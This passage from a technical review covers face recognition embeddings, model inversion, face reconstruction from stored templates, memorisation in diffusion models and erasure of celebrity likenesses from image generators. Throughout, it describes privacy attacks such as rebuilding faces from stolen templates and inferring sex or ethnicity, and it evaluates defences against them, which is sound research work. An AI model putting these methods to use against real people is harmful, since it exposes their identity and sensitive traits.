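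For the LLaVA models, the evidence suggests that the network represents a person's face and name separately and has to connect them. The model can recognise the face and can recall the facts from the name, but it doesn't reliably get from the face to the facts. Writing the name down often fixes this. In Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL, the face and the name seem to converge early enough to use the same lookup. This doesn't prove they produce the same representation of the person, because two different vectors can pass through the same layers.

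Editing a model's weights could provide a better test. Researchers could use only Robin Williams's name to change the model's answer about who his spouse was, then ask the same question with his photograph. If the name and photograph shared a representation, the model would give the new answer. If it still gave the old one, the face would have its own route to the fact.

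## Face recognition embeddings and the faces recovered from them

The software that unlocks a phone for its owner's face only has to determine whether two photographs show the same person, so it doesn't need the owner's name or birthplace. It uses a face recognition network, which turns each photograph into an embedding. Training places embeddings of the same person close together and embeddings of different people far apart. Such a network can tell people apart even when its weights contain no information about them.

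### Two ways to train the network

Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin at Google trained their network on groups of three photographs: an anchor, another photograph of the same person, and a photograph of somebody else. In *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015), the embedding *f* is a list of 128 numbers scaled to length 1, so every face is a point on a sphere. The triplet loss for an anchor *a*, a matching photograph *p* and a non-matching photograph *n* is

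$$L = \max\big(0,\ \|f(a)-f(p)\|^2 - \|f(a)-f(n)\|^2 + 0.2\big)$$

The loss is zero when the other person's photograph is farther from the anchor than the matching one by at least 0.2 in squared distance. If the squared distances are 0.6 to the matching photograph and 0.7 to the other person's, the loss is 0.6 − 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.1, so training pulls the matching pair together and pushes the other photograph away. If the other person's photograph were at 1.5, the loss would be zero and the network would learn nothing from the group. Most random groups have zero loss, so the team selected photographs of other people that were still too close to the anchor. The training data contained 100 to 200 million face images of about 8 million people.

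Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, trained the network as a classifier instead. Its last layer has one vector for each person in the training data, which acts as the centre of that person's photographs. For each photograph, the network calculates the angle θ between its embedding and every centre. The loss is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y + m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y + m)} + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{s\cos\theta_j}}$$

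where *y* is the right person, *s* is a scale of 64, and *m* is a margin of 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. The margin makes the task harder during training by treating the right person's centre as farther away than it is.

Suppose a photograph is 40 degrees from its own centre and 60 degrees from the nearest other centre. Without the margin, the right person would get practically all of the probability, and training would barely change anything. The margin makes the 40 degrees count as 69, which lowers the right person's probability to below 0.02%, so training keeps pulling the photograph towards its own centre. In Deng and colleagues' training run, the typical angle between a photograph and its centre fell from about 90 degrees to about 30.

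The last layer stores a separate vector for each person, but Deng and colleagues discard that layer after training and keep only the part of the network that produces embeddings.

### One verification decision

To compare two embeddings of length 1, a system can calculate their cosine similarity by multiplying the numbers in the same positions and adding the results. Real embeddings have 128 or 512 numbers, but three are enough for an example. Suppose a phone has stored the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0) for its owner. A new photograph with the embedding (0.6, 0.8, 0) has a similarity of 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.96. One with the embedding (0, 0.6, 0.8) has a similarity of only 0.36.

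The system accepts a photograph if its similarity is above a threshold. Schroff and colleagues illustrate their method with a threshold of 1.1 on the squared distance. For embeddings of length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, so this threshold corresponds to a similarity of 0.45. At that threshold, the phone would unlock for the first photograph but not the second.

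A lower threshold accepts more photographs of the owner but also more of other people. Researchers therefore measure how many same-person pairs a system accepts at a fixed rate of false matches. Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *TEMPER*, tested ArcFace embeddings on the IJB-C benchmark. At a false match rate of one in 1,000, the system accepted 97.6% of same-person pairs, and at one in 10,000 it accepted 96.3%. Even a low rate can be too high for searching a large database. At one in 1,000, comparing one photograph with photographs of a million strangers produces about 1,000 false matches.

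### People the network never saw

CLIP's person neurons, which also respond to written names, developed for people who appeared in its training data, but a face recognition network has to work for people it wasn't trained on. Schroff and colleagues tested theirs on about a million photographs of people absent from the training data. Deng and colleagues also removed any overlap between the people in training and testing. After training on about 10,000 people, their network correctly classified 99.5% of pairs of photographs as showing the same person or different people on a standard benchmark, 95.6% on one with large differences in pose and 95.2% on one with large age gaps.

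This works because the network learns general dimensions on which faces differ during training, and each individual is a point in the space they define. Relatively few dimensions are enough to match most same-person pairs. Öztürk and colleagues reduced ArcFace's 512-dimensional embeddings to their principal components, the directions along which the embeddings vary most. At a false match rate of one in 1,000, the system still accepted 97.0% of same-person pairs with 128 components and 82.3% with 22.

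This is close to what the shared-properties hypothesis describes. The weights contain general knowledge about people, while the stored embedding, called a template, contains the knowledge specific to one person. A company can remove a customer by deleting their template, without changing the network or anyone else's template. No method removes a person as cleanly from a language model. But if the customer's photographs were also in the training data, deleting the template doesn't undo the photographs' effect on the weights.

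Networks trained for other purposes also develop an identity space. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) shows that CLIP's embeddings cluster by person. Removing 192 directions from the embeddings reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at recognizing people to near chance, while the embeddings remained useful for other tasks. A more complex classifier might still identify people.

### What else an embedding contains

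Face recognition embeddings vary between photographs of the same person, though ideally they would be identical. According to earlier work reviewed in *Beyond Identity* (2020), they contain information about head pose, lighting, image quality and whether the picture came from a video, as well as the person's sex, age and race. They can also be used to predict social traits such as "warm" and "anxious", but these predictions probably reflect how people judge faces more than anyone's character.

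Öztürk and colleagues trained classifiers on some people's templates and tested them on other people's. The best classifier predicted sex with 96.0% accuracy (chance is 50%) and ethnicity, from four groups, with 90.0% accuracy (chance is 25%). Anyone who steals a database of templates could therefore infer such attributes without reconstructing any faces.

An attribute can be hard to remove from an embedding, and a failed probe is weak evidence that the information is gone. The team applied an existing method that erases the directions a linear classifier could use to predict the attribute. A linear classifier's accuracy on sex fell from 65.1% to 48.0%, but a nonlinear classifier's barely changed, going from 95.8% to 96.0%.

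A template also can't identify people perfectly while hiding an attribute that identity determines, such as sex, because anyone with another labelled template of the same person could match the two and look the attribute up. The team's own method brought predictions of sex close to chance, but the system then accepted only 82.4% of same-person pairs, down from 97.6%. When the method was applied to ethnicity, the system accepted 79.6%, and classifiers trained on data more like the test data could still predict ethnicity somewhat better than chance.

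### Single units or patterns?

If each person had a dedicated unit in the embedding, deleting most of the units would make most people unrecognizable. Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020), in *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*, tested this prediction with 22,357 photographs of 3,531 people. They kept random subsets of a network's 512 top-layer units and measured the chance that two photographs of one person were more alike than two photographs of different people.

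| Units kept | Score (0.5 is guessing) |
|---|---|
| 512 | about 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.72 |

The choice of which units to keep hardly mattered. Every unit helped to separate people, and the units' responses were almost uncorrelated, so each contributed different information. On average, differences between people accounted for 69% of the variation in a unit's response. That figure is somewhat inflated because, with only about six photographs per person, even random responses would have given about 16%.

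Information about sex and viewpoint was spread across more units than information about identity. With all 512 units, a classifier identified sex correctly 91.1% of the time, and another method predicted the head's horizontal angle to within about 7 degrees. With 32 units, predictions of the angle were no better than chance. Single units mixed identity, sex and viewpoint, but the principal components partly separated them. Identity was mainly in the first 150 components, sex in roughly the next 50, and viewpoint in later ones. Parde and colleagues conclude that meaning lies in directions across many units.

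Some networks nevertheless have units that look like person neurons. In *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022) showed a face recognition network ten photographs of each of 50 celebrities. Some units responded selectively to one celebrity and others to several. But these units also helped to distinguish 50 other people, so they can't have been dedicated to the original celebrities. As with the Jennifer Aniston neuron, a small test can make a unit look more selective than it is.

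Ablation supports the same conclusion. Silencing all the single-celebrity units did about as much damage as silencing a random 10% of the network's units, and silencing the units for several celebrities did even less. The network can evidently identify people from the patterns that remain.

### Recovering a typical face from a classifier

Sometimes a network's outputs or internal vectors can be turned back into a face. One method, model inversion, targets a classifier trained to name particular people. The attacker chooses a name and searches for an image that the classifier assigns to that name with high confidence. If the image looks like the person, the weights contained information about their appearance. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, distinguishes recovering an individual training example from recovering a typical member of a class. Model inversion usually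 recovers a typical member, and the face need not match any photograph in the training data.

Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, introduced model inversion attacks on face recognition. They recovered recognizable faces given only a person's name and access to the model. They also found that simple defences, such as rounding the model's confidence values, could stop their attacks with almost no loss of accuracy.

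Deep networks were more difficult. According to *The Secret Revealer* (2020), earlier attempts to invert neural networks had not produced convincing results. One likely reason is that a classifier can assign a name with high confidence to an image that doesn't look like a face at all. The paper's solution was to use a generative model, which has learned from other photographs what faces look like. The search then covers only images that the generator can produce. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, summarize the approach of recent attacks as

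$$w^* = \arg\min_w \big(-\log P(y \mid G(w)) + \lambda\, L_{\text{prior}}(w)\big)$$

Here *G* is the generator, *w* is the list of numbers from which it makes an image, and *P* is the probability that the classifier assigns to the person *y*. The first term favours images that the classifier identifies as that person, and the second, weighted by λ, favours realistic faces. The recovered face combines general knowledge about faces from the generator with information specific to the person from the classifier.

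Attacks differ in how much access to the model they need. *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* (2025) describes the 2015 face algorithm as using gradients, which requires access to the model's internals. *Robust Privacy* (2026) cites a later attack that needs only the predicted label, without confidence values. It works by observing when small changes to an image change the label.

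### Rebuilding a face from a stored embedding

The other form of inversion reconstructs a face from a template. The person may never have appeared in the network's training data, so a successful reconstruction shows what information the template contains about them, but not whether the weights contain any.

Early methods trained a network to convert embeddings directly into pictures, which were often blurry. More recent methods use large image generators. *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (2025) gives the example of Arc2Face, a generator trained on millions of faces from the web that takes an ArcFace embedding as input. An embedding from a different recognition system must first be converted into an ArcFace embedding, because each network arranges faces differently.

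Han, Li and Denzler (2026), in *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, trained a small network to do this translation. They assume an attacker has obtained a template and can submit pictures to the recognition system and receive their embeddings. The attacker doesn't need access to the system's internals or training data, because a public collection of faces is enough to learn the translation.

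The team tested the method on 1,000 photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, using only people who were not in the method's training data. They checked whether four other recognition systems matched the rebuilt faces to the right people, with each system's threshold set for a false match rate of 1%.

| System that produced the template | Average match rate |
|---|---|
| IRSE50 | 83.7% |
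| IR152 | 77.2% |
| DCTDP (privacy-preserving) | 84.4% |
| HFCF (privacy-preserving) | 83.1% |
| PartialFace (privacy-preserving) | 83.9% |
| MinusFace (privacy-preserving) | 67.6% |
| IRSE50, without translation | 7.5% |

Most privacy-preserving systems hide the photograph but don't protect the embedding directly, which explains why three of the four offered no more protection than ordinary systems. *FaceLinkGen* (2026) likewise found that attributes such as sex, age and skin colour remained visible in faces regenerated from privacy-preserving systems' templates.

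The match rates behind these averages vary widely. For IRSE50, the rate was 99.2% on one of the four systems and 65.7% on another. With lower-quality source photographs, the average for IRSE50 fell to 63.3%. A false match rate of 1% is also lenient, ten times the rate that Öztürk and colleagues used for their main results, and fewer rebuilt faces would pass a stricter check.

An attacker may not need the whole template to rebuild a face. When Han and colleagues rebuilt faces from less than 30% of each template's numbers, ArcFace still matched 32.5% of the faces. This fits Parde and colleagues' finding that a small random sample of units is enough to identify many people.

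### What a recovered face proves

The generator produces a complete, realistic face even if the template contains very little, so a sharp picture isn't strong evidence that the model contained all of its details. Han and colleagues always instructed their generator to make a front portrait, so the pose of a rebuilt face doesn't come from the template. Skin texture or the exact shape of an ear may be generic too, and a successful match doesn't show that every visible detail is correct.

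Sometimes researchers deliberately add information from outside the template. Dai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-FTI*, observe that earlier methods over-smooth the eyes, nose and mouth. They combine the template with CLIP's representations of facial features, which gives sharper features and better match rates. The added information also makes it harder to tell how much of a recovered face came from the template alone.

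A good control is to destroy the information about the person and see what remains. *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* (2026) used this control on networks that run partly on a user's device and partly on a server. The study tried to rebuild faces from only the positions of the most active units, without their strengths. The decoder wasn't trained on the people in the test, so it couldn't retrieve memorized faces. With the correct positions, the rebuilt faces remained specific to each person. Scrambling the positions made the faces drift towards a generic one. The likeness must therefore have come from the positions, and the generic face from the decoder.

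To evaluate a model inversion attack, researchers normally train a second classifier on the same people as the target model and count the attack as successful if this classifier recognizes the recovered face. Ho and colleagues argue that this overstates success. The attack searches for an image that raises the target model's confidence, and that image can contain patterns that mean nothing to a human observer. A second classifier with similar training may respond to the same patterns.

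To test this, they used Google's Gemini 2.0 to compare each recovered face with four real photographs of the person. On real photographs, Gemini accepted 93.8% of matching pairs and 4.4% of pairs showing different people. In one attack on a classifier trained on the FaceScrub collection, the usual evaluator counted 91.4% of the recovered faces as successes, while Gemini accepted only 28.4%. The evaluator passed 94.6% of the faces Gemini accepted and 90.1% of those Gemini rejected, so it hardly distinguished between the two groups.

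The evaluator was selective, accepting fewer than 1% of unrelated photographs when the team assigned them to random people from FaceScrub. The rejected reconstructions evidently contained something specific to the target's label, but not a recognizable likeness. This matters for privacy because a pattern that only a classifier responds to wouldn't help anyone recognize the person in the street.

The team checked Gemini's judgement on real photographs, but it may be too strict with generated ones. In an extreme case, the success rate was 72.5% by the usual measure and 1.6% by Gemini's judgement. The generator in that case was trained on faces in artworks, and Gemini may have rejected some of its images because of their style.

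The choice of generator also affects what an attack can recover. In another test, Gemini accepted 79.8% of faces when the generator was trained on other photographs in the CelebA collection, but only 44.9% when it was trained on a different collection. The classifier's weights held the same information both times, so a low success rate may mean only that the generator couldn't produce the right kind of face.

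### Do the defences work?

Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) argue the opposite in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, that standard tests understate how much a model reveals. Researchers usually test every defence with the same attack and settings. A defence can then look effective because it disrupts that attack's search, even if the information is still in the weights. Smith and colleagues made simple changes to the search and tested the defences again. The table shows recovery rates for classifiers trained on FaceScrub, as measured by the usual evaluator.

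| Defence | Classifier's accuracy | Recovery, standard attack | Recovery, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.3% | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| MID | 95.0% | 39.1% | 59.0% |
| TL-DMI | 89.1% | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| RoLSS-SSF | 86.9% | 34.3% | 49.2% |
| Trap-MID | 92.6% | 40.1% | 87.3% |
| NegLS | 91.1% | 10.5% | 69.2% |

NegLS, which weakens the signal that the attack follows, looked like the best of these defences until the attack changed. MID, which limits how much the classifier's output depends on details of the input, did not reduce accuracy here, but more than half of the attacks still succeeded.

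Ho and colleagues' objection could apply to these figures too, since the usual evaluator may have counted faces that nobody would recognize. But Smith and colleagues also measured how far the recovered faces were from real photographs in FaceNet's embedding space. For NegLS, the distance fell from 1.22 to 0.80, about the same as for the undefended classifier under the standard attack. At least part of the increase therefore seems genuine.

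Both research groups agree that the choice of evaluator matters. Smith and colleagues judged the same images with a second evaluator, which they had trained to resist small, deliberate changes to a picture. Such training makes a network rely more on features that people can see. With this evaluator, the standard attack's recovery rate against the undefended classifier fell from 82.3% to 46.3%, in line with Ho and colleagues' complaint. Against a classifier that also had this kind of training, the rate rose from 43.0% to 90.1%, so the usual test can either overstate or understate recovery.

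This result also suggests why it is hard to protect the people in the training data. A classifier that recognizes people by visible features, such as the shape of the eyes, is harder to fool with tiny changes to a picture, but an attacker needs those same features to draw a likeness. Smith and colleagues found that, across the defences they tested, classifiers that were harder to fool tended to reveal more. One experimental method, AT-AT, kept the classifier's accuracy at 94.1% and held recovery to 5.8% even under the strongest attack. But it did so by deliberately making the classifier easier to fool, so it isn't a practical defence.

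Other defences reduce accuracy more directly. On CelebA, RoLSS-SSF held recovery to 4.5%, but the classifier's accuracy fell from 84.5% to 42.8%. A classifier that misidentifies most people contains less information about them to recover.

Stored templates need different protection, because an attacker who has one no longer needs the classifier. *Shielding Latent Face Representations From Privacy Attacks* (2025) recommends encryption, partly because a classifier can infer attributes such as sex and age even from a supposedly irreversible hash of an embedding. But Han and colleagues note that encryption-based methods require a lot of computation and can make recognition less accurate.

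Methods that need less computation scramble each template with a transformation that still allows comparisons. Han and colleagues trained their translation network on templates scrambled by three such methods. Faces rebuilt from unscrambled templates matched the right person 83.1% of the time on average across the four systems, compared with about 20% for PolyProtect, 28% for SlerpFace and 66% for MLP-Hash. Even the better methods gave uneven protection, since one of the four systems still matched 79% of the faces rebuilt from SlerpFace templates. MLP-Hash may be stronger in practice, because it is meant to scramble each person's template differently. The test used the same random setting for everyone, which makes the scrambling much easier to learn.

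## Real people's likeness in image generators and its erasure

An image generator can draw a celebrity from the name alone, whereas a face recognition system needs a photograph. The generator's weights must therefore contain information about the celebrity's face and link it to the name. Researchers have tried to remove named people from image generators, mostly from versions of Stable Diffusion, whose weights anyone can download.

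### From a name to a face

Most of these generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, describe how training mixes a picture *x* with random noise ε:

$$x' = \sqrt{a_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\varepsilon$$

The number $a_t$ falls from 1 to 0 as the step *t* rises. At $a_t = 0.64$, for example, the mixture is 0.8 times the picture plus 0.6 times the noise. The network has to predict the noise from the mixture and the caption. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, often over about 50 steps. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end.

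The name enters through a text encoder. In the first versions of Stable Diffusion, this is the text half of CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions. The encoder produces one vector for each token of the prompt. Cross-attention layers in the denoising network then convert each vector $c_i$ into a key and a value:

$$k_i = W_k c_i, \qquad v_i = W_v c_i$$

Each region of the unfinished picture has a query vector, which the layer compares with the keys to get a weight for every token. The layer then adds the weighted sum of the values to that region. In an invented example, a region near the eyes might give "Obama" a weight of 0.6, "Barack" 0.3 and "photo" 0.1. The value for "Obama" would then supply most of what the text contributes to that region.

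At each step, the model usually predicts the noise twice, with the prompt and without it, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{none}} + \alpha\,(\epsilon_{\text{name}} - \epsilon_{\text{none}})$$

If one number in the prediction is 0.5 without the name and 0.7 with it, a strength α of 3 gives 0.5 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.1.

A person's identity appears late in this process. *MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the actors Paul Walker and Paul Wesley. A portrait of either man begins as a vague outline that could become almost anyone, and the details that identify him come later. The model therefore uses general knowledge of faces before knowledge of the specific person, although it uses the same weights for both.

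Newer generators such as FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 use transformers. They put the text and the pieces of the picture into one sequence, and joint attention passes information between them in both directions. They predict a velocity, the direction from noise towards a picture, instead of the noise itself. In *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) point out that these models still have a narrow layer between the text encoder and the rest of the network, through which everything in the prompt must pass.

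### How many photographs a likeness takes

*How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin et al., 2024) estimated how many training photographs of a person Stable Diffusion needs before it can draw them recognizably. Training new models on different numbers of photographs would have cost about $10 million for a single person, so the researchers compared people who already appeared in the training data more or less often.

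Researchers generated 1,000 close-up portraits of each of 400 celebrities and 400 politicians, and used face embeddings to compare them with real photographs. They then used an algorithm to look for the number of training photographs of a person at which the similarity jumped.

| Model | Photographs needed, celebrities | Photographs needed, politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 | 364 | 234 |
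| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 527 | 369 |

The similarity scores agreed well with the ratings of 15 human judges (rank correlation 0.85). The older models were trained on 2.3 billion captioned pictures, so 364 photographs are about one in six million. For people with far fewer photographs, the similarity was usually close to zero, so a generator probably can't draw most private individuals from their names.

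Some training pictures help a model learn a person's likeness more than others. Cacee Cobb appears in 706 training pictures but is alone in only six, and the model draws her poorly. Politicians appear alone about twice as often as celebrities, which may explain why the model needs fewer pictures of them to reproduce their likeness. A caption can also name someone who isn't in the picture, as with Mary Lee Pfeiffer, Tom Cruise's mother.

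The model drew the actress Thandiwe Newton well although that spelling of her name matched only 172 photographs. She seemed to be an exception only because the count missed another 12,177 photographs that used the spelling "Thandie Newton", and the text encoder gives the two spellings almost the same vector. This similarity should help an erasure method cover variants of a name, but it also suggests that erasing one person could affect others with similar names.

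### Copies of single photographs

An image generator can produce a recognizable likeness of a person without copying any photograph. Nasr's team asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama, and the result was clearly him. The researchers measured pixel differences on a scale from 0 to 1 and counted an image as a copy only if it was within 0.15 of a training picture. The Obama image was more than 0.3 away from every training picture. The prompt "Ann Graham Lotz", the name of an American evangelist, did produce a copy, 0.031 away from her portrait in the training data.

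To find more such copies, Nasr and colleagues generated 500 pictures from the caption of each of the 350,000 most duplicated training pictures. They looked for captions that kept producing nearly the same picture. Ninety-four of the results met the distance rule, and checking by eye raised the total to 109. A recognizable person was the main subject of 58% of the copied pictures.

Most of the copied pictures had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data, partly because the search concentrated on duplicates. Google's Imagen reproduced 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated pictures in its own training data. It also reproduced three of 500 unusual pictures that appeared only once, whereas Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000. A model may therefore copy someone's photograph even if it appears only once in the training data.

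A memorized photograph is close to a separate store, but it holds one picture rather than a person. The copy of Lotz's portrait reproduces its pose and lighting, but doesn't show that the model could draw her from the side. To draw a new picture of Obama, the model has to use what many photographs of him have in common.

### Adding a person from a few photographs

Users can also teach a generator to draw someone it has never learned about. *An Image is Worth One Word* (2022) introduced Textual Inversion, which finds a vector for a made-up word so that the word makes the model draw the new subject. The model's weights stay unchanged, and the user can put the word into ordinary prompts. *DreamBooth* (2022) fine-tunes the model itself. These methods typically need only three to five pictures, according to *The Big Data Myth* (2023).

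This is far fewer than the 364 photographs in Verma's estimate because personalization concentrates on one person and starts with a model that can already draw faces. In the original training, photographs of one person are scattered among billions of others.

In Stable Diffusion 1.4, a word vector has 768 numbers, while the model has about 890 million parameters, so the vector can hardly contain everything needed to draw skin, eyes and shadows. The model supplies this general information, and the vector specifies which person to draw, much as a stored template identifies a customer of a face recognition system. This fits the shared-properties hypothesis.

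However, it doesn't prove that the model represents celebrities in the same way. A single vector may also capture a face only roughly. *The Big Data Myth* notes that preserving a subject's distinctive details in new pictures is very hard.

Fine-tuning on one person can also damage the model's ability to draw people in general. *DreamBooth* counters this with an extra loss that keeps training the model on the broader class, such as "a person", while it learns the individual.

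### Training a model away from a name

*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) method and tested it on art styles, objects and nudity. Other researchers later applied it to people.

ESD starts with two copies of the model and freezes one of them. The other copy begins to draw the person and stops partway. The frozen copy then predicts the noise in the unfinished picture twice, with the name and without it. Training moves the edited model's prediction for the name towards

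$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_{\text{none}} - \eta\,(\epsilon_{\text{name}} - \epsilon_{\text{none}})$$

where η sets the strength. With the numbers from the earlier example and η = 1, the target is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The name used to raise the prediction from 0.5 to 0.7, and now it lowers it to 0.3. The researchers repeat this for 1,000 training steps. They need no photographs of the person, because the frozen model's own knowledge provides the target.

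The result depends on which weights the training changes. One version, ESD-x, changes only the cross-attention layers, which the researchers call a "gateway to the prompt". Another, ESD-u, changes the other layers, which contribute to a visual concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

Erasing Van Gogh's style with ESD-x had little effect on other artists' styles, while erasing it with ESD-u also removed some of its features from their pictures. If faces work the same way, ESD-x breaks the link between a person's name and their likeness but leaves much of the likeness in other layers.

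### Rewriting the attention weights

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, calculate new cross-attention weights directly instead of training them. Their method, UCE, looks for the matrix *W* that minimizes

$$\sum_{i \in E}\|W c_i - W^{\text{old}} c_i^*\|^2 + \sum_{j \in P}\|W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j\|^2$$

Here *E* is the list of concepts to erase and *P* is the list of concepts to preserve. To erase a celebrity, $c_i$ would be the vector for the name and $c_i^*$ the vector for a replacement such as "a person". The first sum makes the name produce the replacement's keys and values, and the second keeps the keys and values for the names in *P* as they were.

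UCE generalizes MEMIT, the method for editing facts in language models. Its edit has an exact solution, which takes less than a minute to compute. But UCE protects only the people on its preserved list. Pictures of anyone else may change if the vector for their name is similar to the vector for an erased name.

UCE also makes unrelated pictures worse when it erases many artists. The researchers erased up to 1,000 artists from Stable Diffusion and scored its pictures of ordinary scenes with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how much two sets of pictures differ. Lower scores are better. The original model scored 14.5, and the score rose to 15.1 after 100 erasures and 72.4 after 500.

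### Removing a hundred celebrities

Lu, Wang and colleagues designed MACE to remove many people at once. The text encoder mixes information between tokens. When the researchers replaced the vector for "puppy" with the one that marks the end of the prompt, the model still drew a puppy. MACE therefore first changes the cross-attention weights so that the other words in a prompt no longer carry information about a person's name.

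MACE then trains a small weight change for each person, which reduces the attention from the person's region of the picture to the name. This training focuses on the later part of denoising, when the identity becomes clear. Finally, MACE combines the weight changes in a way that limits interference between them.

The team tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 100 celebrities to erase and 100 to keep. They measured likeness with GIPHY's celebrity detector, which is designed to name the person in each picture. The table also shows results with parts of the method left out.

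| Version | Erased people recognized | Other people recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 96.5% | 93.9% |
| First step only | 67.8% | 85.1% |
| Individual changes averaged, no focus on late denoising | 0.1% | 32.2% |
| Individual changes combined properly, no focus on late denoising | 18.7% | 61.8% |
| Full method | 4.3% | 84.6% |

Averaging the changes made the erased people almost unrecognizable, but it also ruined the likenesses of two thirds of the others. Focusing the changes on the late denoising steps improved both scores, which supports the idea that changes to the early steps also affect everyone who shares part of an erased person's name. After the full method had erased Bill Clinton, the model could still draw Bill Murray, but recognition of people who were not meant to be erased still fell by about nine points.

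A low recognition score can be misleading, because the detector also fails when a picture contains no face. Lu, Wang and colleagues found that ESD often produced pictures without a face for erased celebrities. *TEA* (2026) therefore also reports the share of pictures that contain a face. In its tests with one, five and ten erased celebrities, UCE and the paper's own method both removed the likeness but still produced faces, in more than 98% of pictures for UCE and at least 96.8% for the paper's method.

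### Damage to other people

Most erasure research has used older versions of Stable Diffusion. In *GEM*, Grebe, Braun and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on FLUX.1 [dev], a newer open model. Their own method trains the model towards its prediction for a harmless prompt and away from its original prediction for the name. They erased either Albert Einstein or Angela Merkel, then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to check 100 pictures of the erased person and to measure how often it still recognized Nelson Mandela, Hillary Clinton and Barack Obama.

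| Method | Einstein still recognized | Others recognized after erasing Einstein | Merkel still recognized | Others recognized after erasing Merkel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 1% | 55% | 0% | 68% |
| UCE | 0% | 77% | 0% | 73% |
| EraseFlow | 2% | 58% | 0% | 17% |
| GEM | 1% | 83% | 0% | 75% |

Every method removed the target almost completely, but even the best ones lost about a fifth of the likenesses they should have kept. The same methods did less damage, on average, when the researchers erased a cartoon character and checked three others. UCE, for example, kept 95% of the other characters but only about 75% of the other people. Real faces may have more in common than these cartoon characters do. This is weak evidence because the test covered only two erased people and two erased characters.

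*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) likewise says that celebrities are difficult because they "share a strong face prior", or generic knowledge of what faces look like. When an earlier method, AdaVD, erased Bruce Lee, pictures of Tom Cruise changed most, with an FID of 13.1, compared with 5.1 to 6.7 for Marilyn Monroe, Melania Trump and Anne Hathaway. The paper's own method reduced the damage to all four, but Cruise was still the most affected. He is the only man among them, so the damage may depend on physical resemblance to Lee.

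*Automating Evaluation of Diffusion Model Unlearning with (Vision-) Language Model World Knowledge* (2025) found a similar pattern with fictional characters. Erasing Mickey Mouse did the most damage to similar characters, including Donald Duck and Goofy. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) argues that overlap between similar concepts limits how cleanly any method can erase one of them. A concept often overlaps mostly with a few close neighbours, so averaging over many unrelated concepts can hide the damage. The paper therefore measures damage to neighbours separately.

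Pictures of two people are also difficult, because the model has to change one face and leave the other alone. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) tested prompts that name one celebrity to erase, such as Elon Musk, and one to keep. Most existing methods either altered the whole picture or failed to remove the intended person.

Some researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for features that belong to only one person. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) selects features specific to 50 celebrities by comparing them with 100 other celebrities and 1,000 general captions. *EraseSAE* (2026) does something similar for a video generator.

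*EraseSAE* reports that a rival method reduced recognition of Donald Trump to 3%, but also reduced recognition to 52.1% for people it should have preserved. The paper's own method assigns each identity a separate set of features during training. This separation helps with erasure, but it doesn't show that the original model stored people separately.

### Who appears instead

After UCE, a prompt for an erased celebrity usually produces another person, partly because the researchers choose a replacement. But the replacement can produce a convincing picture only if the model still has its generic knowledge of people. The model can evidently draw a believable face without the information that identified the celebrity.

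ESD may produce pictures without faces because its formula reverses the difference between the model's predictions for "Bill Clinton" and for an empty prompt. That difference includes everything the name implies, such as a man's face, so reversing it pushes the model away from faces in general as well as from Clinton's. When UCE uses "a person" as the replacement for his name, it keeps the generic features and removes only those specific to him.

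*All but One* (2023) describes a similar trade-off for erased concepts in general. According to the paper, ESD tends to replace them with something completely unrelated, while mapping a concept to a broader category can affect nearby concepts. Mapping a specific person to "a person" could therefore affect the likenesses of other people.

### Erased or merely unreachable?

A model that no longer draws Einstein when given his name could still contain his likeness. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between making a model avoid a concept and destroying its knowledge of it. The researchers erased ten kinds of object and three art styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then tested whether inputs other than the plain name could bring them back. The table shows results for four of the erasure methods, including STEREO, which is designed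 to withstand such tests.

| Method | Erased concept recognized, ordinary prompt | Erased concept recognized, stronger test | Unrelated concepts recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 71.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 52.2% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 52.8% |

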